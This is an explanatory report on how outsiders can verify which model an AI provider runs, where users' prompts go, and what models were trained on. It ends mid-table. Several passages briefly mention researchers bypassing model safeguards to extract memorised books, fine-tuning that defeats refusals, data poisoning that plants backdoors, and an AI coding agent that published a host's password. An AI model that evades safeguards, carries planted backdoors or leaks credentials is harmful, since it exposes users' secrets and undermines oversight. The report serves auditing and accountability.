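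Fingerprints identify a model's family more reliably than the specific model it was built from. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the most likely next words that 32 models produced for 250 prompts. For the five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, the true base model ranked first among the candidates once and second four times. Models trained separately on identical data were even more alike than models that shared a base, so a strong resemblance doesn't prove that one company copied another's weights.

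The clearest evidence of substitution comes from tests of resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three "shadow APIs", which sell access to leading models in places where the developers do not offer it. Eleven failed the fingerprint test, including two sold as GPT-5 that most resembled a small open model from Z.ai. In a trial where the researchers knew the right answers, the test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At that rate, false alarms would probably account for about one of the eleven failures. The researchers say that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

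*KBF* (2026) reports an even better result on resold models. Its method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 controls. However, it uses the developer's official service as the reference, so it suits customers who distrust a reseller but not those who distrust the developer.

Reproducing published scores is a simpler check. CAISI matched Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. It had earlier matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's published GPQA-Diamond score. CAISI ran these checks to rule out mistakes in its own set-up, and they work well for that purpose. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent.

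A matching score is much weaker evidence about which model a service is running. The small Qwen model that appeared to stand in for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller scored 42.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, against 44.6 for the real model. The difference was clearer on a harder mathematics test, where they scored 3.3 and 14.4 per cent. A matching score could also miss an added system prompt, since instructions about Taiwan would hardly affect the answers to a science exam.

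### Attestation and proofs of inference

All the tests described so far work from the outside, and a provider that recognises them can cheat. Auditors can get stronger evidence if the provider cooperates.

Attestation relies on a processor that holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software does. A user's device sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together so that the server cannot reuse an old reply. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the one published for the audited software. To cover the model too, that software must hash the weights and the system prompt as it loads them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this approach. iPhones send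 requests only to servers that attest to software Apple has listed in a public log.

The slowdown is small. Phala Network, which sells such services, measured it at less than 7 per cent for typical language model requests on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. Physical security is the weak point, because the provider under suspicion in an audit usually has the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and then forge attestations, using equipment that cost under 1,000 dollars.

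The chip's manufacturer may also answer to a state. A signature from a Chinese chip does little to reassure a user in Berlin who doubts a Chinese developer, and the same could be true of American chips and developers for a user in Beijing.

Proofs of inference rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights, and the auditor confirms that it matches the audited model. With each reply, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The user must also be able to confirm the full input, because the proof would still be valid if the provider had added a hidden system prompt.

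The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. By 2024, according to Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in several minutes. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading open models are many times larger than that and answer in seconds. A provider could prove only a random sample of its replies, as long as someone else chose the sample after the replies had gone out.

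A less demanding option is for a checker with its own copy of the weights to rerun some replies. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the checker share a sampling seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so the checker can test an individual reply instead of comparing averages. In another method, TOPLOC, the provider attaches a compact code derived from the model's internal activity, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

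| Method | What the provider must do | Cost | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Use suitable chips and let outsiders inspect the software | Under 7% slower on H100 chips (2024) | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the server, and whoever inspected the software |
| Rerunning replies | Share the seed or attach a code | Small for the provider, but the checker must run the model | The checker, who needs a copy of the weights |
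| Zero-knowledge proof | Commit to the weights and prove replies | Several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model (2024) | The auditor who matched the commitment to the audited model, and the designers of the proof system |

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain faced a similar problem with telephone networks. In 2010, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment it sold to British operators. But the equipment ran binaries, the machine-readable files that a build process produces from source code. To show that the binaries in use came from the code they had examined, the inspectors had to build their own binaries from that code and compare the two sets bit by bit.

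For years they could not do this reliably, because Huawei's build process was too complicated and poorly controlled to give the same result twice. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board, chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official, reported that work to fix this had exposed wider flaws in the process. The board said that until Huawei corrected them, nobody could be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. It attributed the defects it found to poor engineering, not to Chinese state interference.

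In its October 2020 report, the board could still give only limited assurance. By then the government had told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions could lead Huawei to use chips that British officials did not think they could vouch for. Britain dealt with the risk by ordering the equipment removed, without first showing that the inspected code matched the software installed across its networks.

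Model weights are easier to check than Huawei's software in one respect, because they need no build process. Two people can confirm in minutes that they have the same file by comparing hashes. But operators had Huawei's equipment on their premises and could copy the software from it, whereas users of a hosted chatbot have no access to the server. A customer who needs to be sure which weights are running can host an open-weight model itself, as CAISI did, or pay a company it trusts more than the developer to host it.

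## Tracing what happens to users' data

A provider can run exactly the model that auditors examined and still send a copy of every prompt to someone else. Users learn what happens to their prompts mainly from the company's privacy policy. To check whether the company follows that policy, an auditor has to trace a prompt as far as possible.

### The route of a prompt

The app encrypts the prompt and sends it to the provider's first server, which decrypts it for the model to process. The provider usually logs the exchange. It may also pass the prompt to a subcontractor, such as a cloud company that hosts the model, and later add it to the training data for the next model. A government can demand a copy from any company that holds one.

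| Point on the route | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Nearly everything the app sends, on a phone the auditor controls | Different treatment of other users |
| First server | Its address and the owner of the network | What happens to the text after it arrives |
| Log | Nothing directly, though planted data can show that someone read a stored copy | Who can read the log, and how long the company keeps it |
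| Subcontractor | Occasional clues, such as error messages from another company's system | Most transfers from one server to another |
| Training set | Whether a later model repeats a planted fact | Any text the model learned from without repeating it |
| State request | Published totals, in some countries | The request, the accounts it named and the data handed over |

### Watching the traffic

In traffic analysis, the auditor runs the app on their own phone and passes its connections through a computer that records them. To read encrypted traffic, the auditor can install a certificate that makes the phone treat the recording computer as the real server. Some apps check for this, and the auditor then has to modify them. The recording shows what the app sent, when and to which addresses, and public registers usually show who owns the addresses.

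In February 2025 the American security company NowSecure ran this kind of test on DeepSeek's iPhone app. It reported that the app sent some device data unencrypted and sent data to servers of Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

The same month, the Canadian company Feroot Security found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Neither Feroot nor the experts who checked its work for the Associated Press saw any data go there when they logged in from North America, though they couldn't rule it out for other users. Two months later, the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek channelled American users' information directly to the party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*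 (2025). That claim is much stronger than the login tests support, because they detected no transfer and sending data to a state-owned telecoms company is not the same as sending it to the party.

Traffic analysis also can't follow data past the first server it reaches. If the provider forwards prompts from there to a partner, the transfer won't appear in traffic recorded from the user's phone. Outsiders can seldom trace the data further unless the company makes a mistake. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats in plain text. The database showed that DeepSeek was logging chats, but not who besides Wiz had read them.

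### South Korea's inspection of DeepSeek

A regulator can trace data beyond the first server that receives it by demanding documents. DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025 and suspended new downloads a month later, after the country's Personal Information Protection Commission began to investigate. In February the commission told reporters it had confirmed that DeepSeek was communicating with ByteDance, but did not yet know what data was involved. Nam Seok, the commission's head of investigations, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that DeepSeek had since submitted documentation on its overseas transfers.

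The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users or mentioning it in the privacy policy. One of them, Volcano Engine, had received information about users' devices, networks and apps, as well as the full text of their prompts.

The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users, according to RFA. The figure appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. That would count a person 30 times if they opened the app every day, so the number of individual users was probably much smaller.

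DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers. It said it used Volcano Engine to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, and that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance. The commission answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts.

| Problem | Correction | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts went to Volcano Engine | DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete those already sent | A phone test would catch direct transfers, but not forwarding between servers or a copy that survived |
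| Users could not keep their prompts out of training | DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March | The switch exists, but outsiders cannot see whether training respects it |
| The privacy policy left out required details and had no Korean version | DeepSeek submitted a new policy on 28 March and promised a Korean version | Anyone can read the policy |
| The policy said that DeepSeek collected users' typing patterns | DeepSeek said it had never done so and removed the clause | An examination of the app could test this |
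| The app did not check users' ages | DeepSeek added a check | Anyone can try to register |

The typing clause is a reason to be cautious about relying on privacy policies. If DeepSeek's explanation is true, the policy described data collection that never happened and omitted transfers that took place.

The commission issued a non-binding recommendation. If DeepSeek accepted it within ten days, it would count as a legal correction order, and the company would have 60 days to report its progress. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

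The commission confirmed that the transfers of prompts had stopped, and Nam promised at least two follow-up reviews. Deletion is much harder to verify. DeepSeek could show that it had sent Volcano Engine a deletion request, and Volcano Engine could confirm that it had complied, but inspectors in Seoul cannot search every backup in Beijing.

The inspection also depended on DeepSeek's cooperation. The company wanted its app back in Korean stores, so it had good reason to hand over documents, but it could have left out a transfer that the commission didn't already suspect.

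The transfers went to companies, and the reported findings do not show whether the Chinese state saw any of the data. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the case, said Beijing would never require companies to collect or store data "in a manner that violates the law", according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025). That statement does not rule out lawful demands under China's National Intelligence Law.

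### Canary records

An auditor without a regulator's powers can plant a canary record, a unique piece of data whose later appearance or use shows that someone read, kept or trained on it. The record can be a web link that contains a long random string and leads to the auditor's own server. Thirty-two random hexadecimal characters allow about 3 × 10^38 possible links, so nobody will open the right one by guessing. The record can also be a working password or key to an empty account.

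The auditor puts a different canary, such as a link or a key, in each prompt and records the time, the model, the route and the privacy setting. If someone later opens the link or tries the key, the auditor can look up which prompt it came from.

A used key is stronger evidence than an opened link, because security software automatically opens links to check for malware but doesn't ordinarily log in to strangers' accounts. An opened link still proves that some system extracted it from the prompt, and if it was opened weeks later, that someone stored it.

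The absence of alarms proves much less. Suppose that someone reads a fraction *r* of all prompts and uses a fraction *u* of the canaries they read. With *n* canaries, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *ru*)^*n*

Canaries are good at catching thieves and careless companies but poor at catching spies. A thief who reads one prompt in 1,000 and tries one key in ten would set off an alarm in 63 per cent of tests with 10,000 canaries, and in 95 per cent of tests with 30,000. An intelligence service that reads every prompt but never uses a link or a key has *u* = 0, so it would never set off an alarm, however many canaries the auditor planted.

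### The MiniMax test

The American security company Dragos has run a very large test of this kind. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on 19 November 2026, its chief research officer, HD Moore, reports that the company planted canaries in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how Dragos also traced the routes of the prompts it sent to widely used AI services between July and November. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, because each company along the route wrapped its own error message around the one it had received. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it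 could not identify.

The strongest evidence concerns three hosting companies that Dragos has not named. In late October, Dragos sent one of them a couple of hundred keys in a few short periods, each in a single request, and attackers obtained every request sent in those periods. The host had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, which led Dragos to think the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. At the other two hosts, some stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, meaning the host should not store the text after answering. None of the three companies knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

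In a separate finding, Dragos first described the developer only as a Chinese AI lab but later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Between July and October, something opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to MiniMax's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked against data collection or retention. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, says the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent. Links in prompts sent through American hosts that resell MiniMax's models were opened too, so choosing an American host did not keep the links away from MiniMax.

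One link that Dragos had sent appeared in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days later. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. ByteDance makes Feishu, but many other companies use it, so this does not show that ByteDance received the link.

MiniMax responded on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, the company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that this included requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached outsiders.

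This explanation is plausible for most of the automatic openings. Dragos also recorded some large American providers fetching links again after a request, so the practice is not unique to MiniMax or to China. A delay of several days is odd for a malware check, since the user would already have the answer, but a company might scan old links in batches.

It does not obviously explain the Feishu chat, and MiniMax did not comment on that. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted the full link had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that the whole prompt had been stored, but a log of links would have been enough. Perhaps staff looking into Dragos's complaint searched the log for the eight characters and pasted the result into a chat, where colleagues clicked on it. That would be much less sinister than espionage, though MiniMax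 would still have kept a customer's private link for more than three weeks.

Other evidence is harder to explain by a link scanner. After the links stopped being opened on 22 October, Dragos saw attempts to download private code collections that it had mentioned in its MiniMax prompts. MiniMax did not address these attempts either. Dragos also saw unusual link-related traffic from the Moscow region, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened the links.

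The privacy settings may have been lost before the requests reached MiniMax. A request sent through a reseller can pass through several companies, each of which can read all of it. If one of them dropped the user's privacy setting, MiniMax would have treated the request as an ordinary one. Dragos's figures alone don't show whether MiniMax ignored the setting or never received it.

The evidence shows that MiniMax stored links that users had reason to think it would not keep, and that people in China opened at least one of them. None of it implicates the Chinese state. An official could have demanded the same log, but a careful one would not have opened the links, so this evidence would not reveal it.

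Prompts sent to Chinese models can also leak from American companies. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent published a password belonging to the American host Together AI. An outsider used it to download samples of prompts for three Chinese models, including MiniMax M3, and then tried to use the secrets they contained. Someone who knew only that a key had been stolen might have blamed the model's Chinese developer.

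The test had consequences without any regulator's involvement. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the gateway had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model), some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, which may or may not be the hosts that Dragos found breached. It is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous use. A gateway is well placed to do this because providers that fail its checks lose customers.

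### Evidence from a counterparty's logs

When one company passes data to another, the recipient's logs can reveal it. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of relaying their customers' requests to its Claude models in order to collect the answers. Anthropic called this illicit distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's output.

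The companies were Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total in the report at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for more than 151 million and Moonshot for about 23 million, both between May and July. DeepSeek's 12.1 million came within 14 days in July, or more than 850,000 a day.

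Anthropic said that Moonshot had silently forwarded requests. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of them across 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged only five or six requests a day, about what an ordinary customer might send, so Anthropic would have had to link the accounts to see the pattern.

Logs like these are valuable because the accused companies cannot edit them. A test on the user's phone would not have revealed the transfer, since the phone contacts only Moonshot or DeepSeek. But Anthropic competes with all seven companies and benefits if customers distrust them. It also had to infer who was behind the fraudulent accounts, and outsiders cannot search its logs.

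An auditor could independently check whether Moonshot and DeepSeek forward users' requests to Claude by typing unique phrases, known as canary records, into their apps. The auditor would give Anthropic only some of the phrases and ask it to report any others of the same form that appeared in its logs. If Anthropic reported phrases it had not been given, they must have travelled from the Chinese apps to Claude. Finding none would be less informative, because Moonshot and DeepSeek might forward only some requests or might have stopped forwarding them.

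The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. According to Stan, the CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. By 22 September it had decided on no penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

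Alibaba's campaign was much larger, but one of The Information's reporters explained that the CAC had concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The regulator therefore seems to have cared more about the content of the forwarded requests than their number.

Unlike any foreign auditor, the CAC can question staff and order a product off the market without going to court. But it also directs the companies it is inspecting, and here it wants to stop Chinese users' data from reaching an American company, where American agencies might obtain it. Officials in Washington and Seoul have the reverse worry about DeepSeek. A user in Berlin will not learn from the inquiry whether the Chinese government reads their chats, because the CAC has no reason to investigate that or publish the answer.

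### Inspecting servers and logs

An inspector with access to a company's systems can create test accounts and follow their data through its databases. They can also read the access logs, which record who opened which files, and compare the amount of data leaving the network with the transfers the company has declared. If the two don't match, the inspector knows that some transfer is undeclared. But the company normally supplies the logs and decides which servers to show, so it can mislead an inspector deliberately or by mistake.

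Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the European Union, opened an inquiry in September 2021 into transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok told the commission throughout the inquiry that it did not store this data on servers in China. In April 2025 it corrected this statement. It had discovered in February that a limited amount of the data had been stored there, and said that it had since deleted it.

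By then the inquiry had lasted more than three years, and the commission had the legal power to demand information. TikTok found the error itself and credited the monitoring it had set up for its European data. The false statement may well have been an honest mistake, but the commission had relied on it for years. In July 2025 the commission opened a new inquiry into the storage.

The decision, which the commission announced on 2 May 2025 with a fine of €530 million, mainly concerned remote access. Staff in China could read European data wherever TikTok stored it. EU law required TikTok to show that data accessed this way had protection essentially equivalent to that in Europe, and the commission found that it had not. The commission noted that TikTok itself, in assessing Chinese law, had identified statutes that differ materially from European standards, including the National Intelligence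 Law.

TikTok said it had never received a request for European users' data from the Chinese authorities and had never given them any. The commission could find a breach based on the legal risk and the missing safeguards without proving that any official had seen the data, so its decision did not depend on whether TikTok's claim was true.

### Why secret access leaves so little to find

Compliance with a lawful demand for users' data can look like ordinary work in a company's logs. If an employee with legitimate access often exports records, an export made to meet the demand will look routine. An agency may instead copy the traffic at a data centre or from a network operator, in which case the AI company's logs will not record the copying.

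A state's demands for data may also concern very few people. If a service has 50 million accounts and an agency asks for the chats of 200 users, an auditor who checks 10,000 random accounts has about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. The auditor would still have to recognise from the log what had happened.

Auditors can't rely on interviews to uncover a state's demand for data, because the law can forbid the few employees who know about it to discuss it. Auditors may have to keep quiet too, as the secrecy rule in China's National Intelligence Law would require of a Chinese auditing firm that discovered intelligence work. An American company that receives a secret order can generally tell its lawyers and the people it needs to carry out the order, but not an auditor who wants to publish the findings.

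In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence wanted. Yahoo's security team reportedly found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading. If Reuters was right, specialists with deep access found the program quickly but could not tell from the software that a government had asked for it.

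In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments were obtaining records of smartphone notifications from Apple and Google. Apple then said that the US government had prohibited it from sharing this information, and that it could now include such requests in its public reports. Its earlier reports had not mentioned these requests, and readers could not have known why.

Less is known about how Chinese agencies use their powers over AI companies than about how American agencies use theirs. The United States has a surveillance court, members of Congress with access to classified information and a press that publishes leaks, so some practices become public years later. China has no comparable independent channels. The evidence about American surveillance is therefore better partly because more is disclosed, and it is of little use for judging which government reads more chats.

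### Local hosting, short retention and encryption in use

Auditors can seldom detect secret access, so reducing the data that anyone could secretly obtain is worthwhile. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no prompts to a provider. The anoni.net digest mentions two free programs for this, Ollama and llama.cpp, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends prompts off the machine. The cheapest complete computer on Dragos's list for this purpose costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams only the most sensitive work justifies running their own models.

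Hosting a model locally does not change how it answers. A model that can browse the web or run programs could still send data out, by accident or because of a backdoor, unless the user blocks its connections. The user's own government can also demand that the user hand over the computer.

"Local" sometimes means only that a foreign company stores the data in the user's country. This protects the data much less, because staff abroad may be able to read it remotely, as in TikTok's case. Similarly, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data controlled by providers under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt.

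Deleting data quickly limits what a thief or official can take later. If a provider really deletes chats after 30 days, a demand for last year's chats will produce nothing. But deletion doesn't protect against someone who copies prompts as they arrive, as the attackers apparently did at one of the hosts in Dragos's test. A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. That order was public, but a secret one could have the same effect.

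Settings are also easy to misread. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but users have to separately exclude those that only store them.

Encryption in use protects the prompt while the model is working on it. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only a protected part of the server's processor can decrypt it. Combined with attestation, this can stop the host from reading prompts even if an official orders it to, unless the host changes the software, breaks the hardware's protection or gets help from the chip's manufacturer. It is the only one of these measures that lets people use someone else's server without simply trusting its operator to delete the text.

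The host can still see who connected, when, and roughly how much they wrote. Prompts may leave the protected area if the model searches the web or passes text to an outside filter. A state can also undermine the protection, for instance by ordering the company to send certain users an altered app or to stop offering encryption.

Britain seems to have tried the last of these. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Two weeks later Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain. Customers could see that the feature was gone, but British law barred Apple from saying whether it had received an order.

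## Finding out what a model was trained on

A provider that keeps users' chats can train its next model on them, and a developer that answers to a state can train its model on material that an official chose. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model.

### Memorised text

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In an extraction test, the auditor gives the model the start of a document and checks whether the model continues with the real text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts a passage as extracted if the model reproduces it almost word for word and the passage is too long for the match to be chance.

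*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes using such tests to extract four whole books, including George Orwell's *1984*, nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked.

A model may refuse to recite text that was in its training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all refuse to produce long passages of copyrighted books on request. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers fine-tuned all three on some of an author's books, then recovered passages from books not used in the fine-tuning. The models must have learned those passages earlier.

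Developers have a legal reason to block this kind of test. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that song lyrics an OpenAI model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

Extraction also does not reveal where the developer got the text. A speech by Xi Jinping appears on thousands of websites, so a model that can reproduce it may have learned it from a general web crawl. Because models memorise only part of their training data, failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that the model was not trained on it.

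### Guessing whether one text was in the training data

Most texts leave a fainter trace. In membership inference, the auditor uses the probabilities that a model assigns to a text to guess whether the developer trained on it. For a document *d* of *T* tokens, let

*L*(*d*) = (1/*T*) × [log *p*(first token) + … + log *p*(last token)]

where each *p* is the probability the model gives that token after reading the ones before it. Training on a document usually raises *L*. But *L* is also high for any predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, so the auditor subtracts the value from a reference model that has not seen the document:

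score(*d*) = *L*₁(*d*) − *L*₀(*d*)

Here *L*₁ comes from the audited model and *L*₀ from the reference.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well this works on OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes its data and methods. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a late stage of the model's training, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. For reference they used AI2's own run, which had not included those documents and was a better reference than any real auditor would have.

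Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 per cent on average, but the effect varied widely between documents. The score had an AUROC of 0.767. It identified only 3.8 per cent of the training documents when the researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the documents not used in training.

False alarms can far outnumber correct flags if the developer used few of the tested documents, as with lie detectors. Suppose an auditor runs a test of this accuracy on 100,000 articles from a state newspaper.

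| Articles in the training data | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In the first row, more than 99 of every 100 flagged articles are ones the developer never used. Even in the last row, a flag would be a poor basis for accusing anyone over a single article.

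Repetition makes a document easier to detect. At the same false-positive rate, the test detected roughly 79 per cent of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times. But if only 0.2 per cent of the papers tested had been in the training data, just 13 per cent of the test's flags would be correct.

The best results on larger models are for detecting fine-tuning data, where the dataset is small and the original model can serve as the reference. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.83 over six datasets. On one of them, its method identified 19.8 per cent of the texts used in fine-tuning at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

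It is harder to test whether a text was used in pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Some early methods appeared to work, but often because the "used" texts were older than the "unused" ones, so a classifier could tell them apart without using the model. On fairer tests, the methods did about as well as chance. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no method significantly better than guessing on Pythia models from 2023 with at most 2.8 billion parameters. An auditor with a close reference model can now do better. Without one, every method that Banaei and colleagues tried had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

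### Testing a whole collection

Small effects can be detected by combining evidence from many documents. With AI2's run as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the 5 per cent significance level, that the model had trained on the collection. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model, which an outsider would more often have to use. An auditor of DeepSeek V3.1 could use the original V3 as the reference, but would learn only about text that DeepSeek had added since.

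The evidence remained after the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, with about 89 per cent of the average effect intact.

The comparison documents have to come from the same source as the suspected ones, because a model that trains on some scientific papers also gets better at predicting papers it has never seen. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. An auditor who compared *People's Daily* articles with Wikipedia pages could make the same mistake. A fair comparison would need *People's Daily* articles that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts, which only the newspaper has.

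### Planting canary records before training

An auditor who prepares before training starts can create a fair comparison by writing 40 pairs of similar invented sentences and tossing a coin to decide which sentence in each pair to publish and which to keep secret. A model that was not trained on the published sentences should assign them a higher probability than the secret ones in about half the pairs. The chance of it doing so in 34 or more pairs is about four in a million.

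In the OLMo experiment, the document the model had seen scored higher than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, which would be 34 out of 40. But most of those documents were much longer than a sentence and the reference was ideal, so a real auditor would probably need more pairs or have to publish each sentence many times.

The same design can test a developer's promise not to train on the chats of users who opt out. The auditor turns off training in an app's settings, types in one sentence from each pair, and scores all the sentences on the developer's next open-weight model. If the weights are private and the service doesn't provide probabilities, the auditor can only ask the model to complete the sentences, which works only if the model has memorised them. In either case, a negative result is weak evidence that the developer kept its promise, because it may have trained on other users'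 chats or filtered out odd sentences.

### What the developer's own records add

An auditor with inside access can look at the data instead of inferring what it contains. A data inventory lists each source, how much text came from it and how the developer filtered it. AI2 publishes the data itself, so Banaei and colleagues could search all 8.3 tebibytes for copies of their test documents before they began. A secretive developer could let an auditor run such a search on its premises, but the auditor would still have to trust that the developer had shown all of the data.

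Hashes let an auditor detect later changes to the data. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every data file and publishes one hash of the whole list. If the developer replaces a file before an auditor arrives, the hashes no longer match. Matching hashes do not show that the developer trained on those files, or that it used no others.

To check that the developer used the data it declared, the auditor needs training logs, which record the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the order of the data. In 2023 the computer scientists Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed combining logs and hashes into a "proof of training data". The auditor picks some stretches of the training, repeats them from the saved checkpoints with the declared data, and sees whether the resulting weights match the next checkpoint.

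The OLMo experiment suggests that an auditor can check what a model was trained on by repeating part of its training, if the developer cooperates fully. The researchers reconstructed AI2's data order and repeated a training stage of 50 billion tokens, but repeating the earlier 4 trillion tokens was beyond their budget. The same data can produce slightly different weights on different hardware, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change among them.

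Spot checks take less computing but can miss small additions. If a developer secretly altered 10 of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who repeated 100 at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one. If it altered only one, the chance would be 10 per cent. One altered stretch could be enough to plant a backdoor, since Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 documents could plant a simple one in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

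A zero-knowledge proof of training would let an auditor check how a model was trained without repeating any of the training or seeing the data, but it is slow to produce. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

Even a perfect proof would only link the weights to a dataset. It would not show who chose the data, so a model trained entirely on articles selected by a propaganda department could pass.

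### The EU's training-data summary

The European Union's AI Act requires any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, even if the model's weights are openly released. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, such as the first DeepSeek-R1.

Developers must use a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

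| Subject | What the developer has to state | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A broad band, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text | The exact amount |
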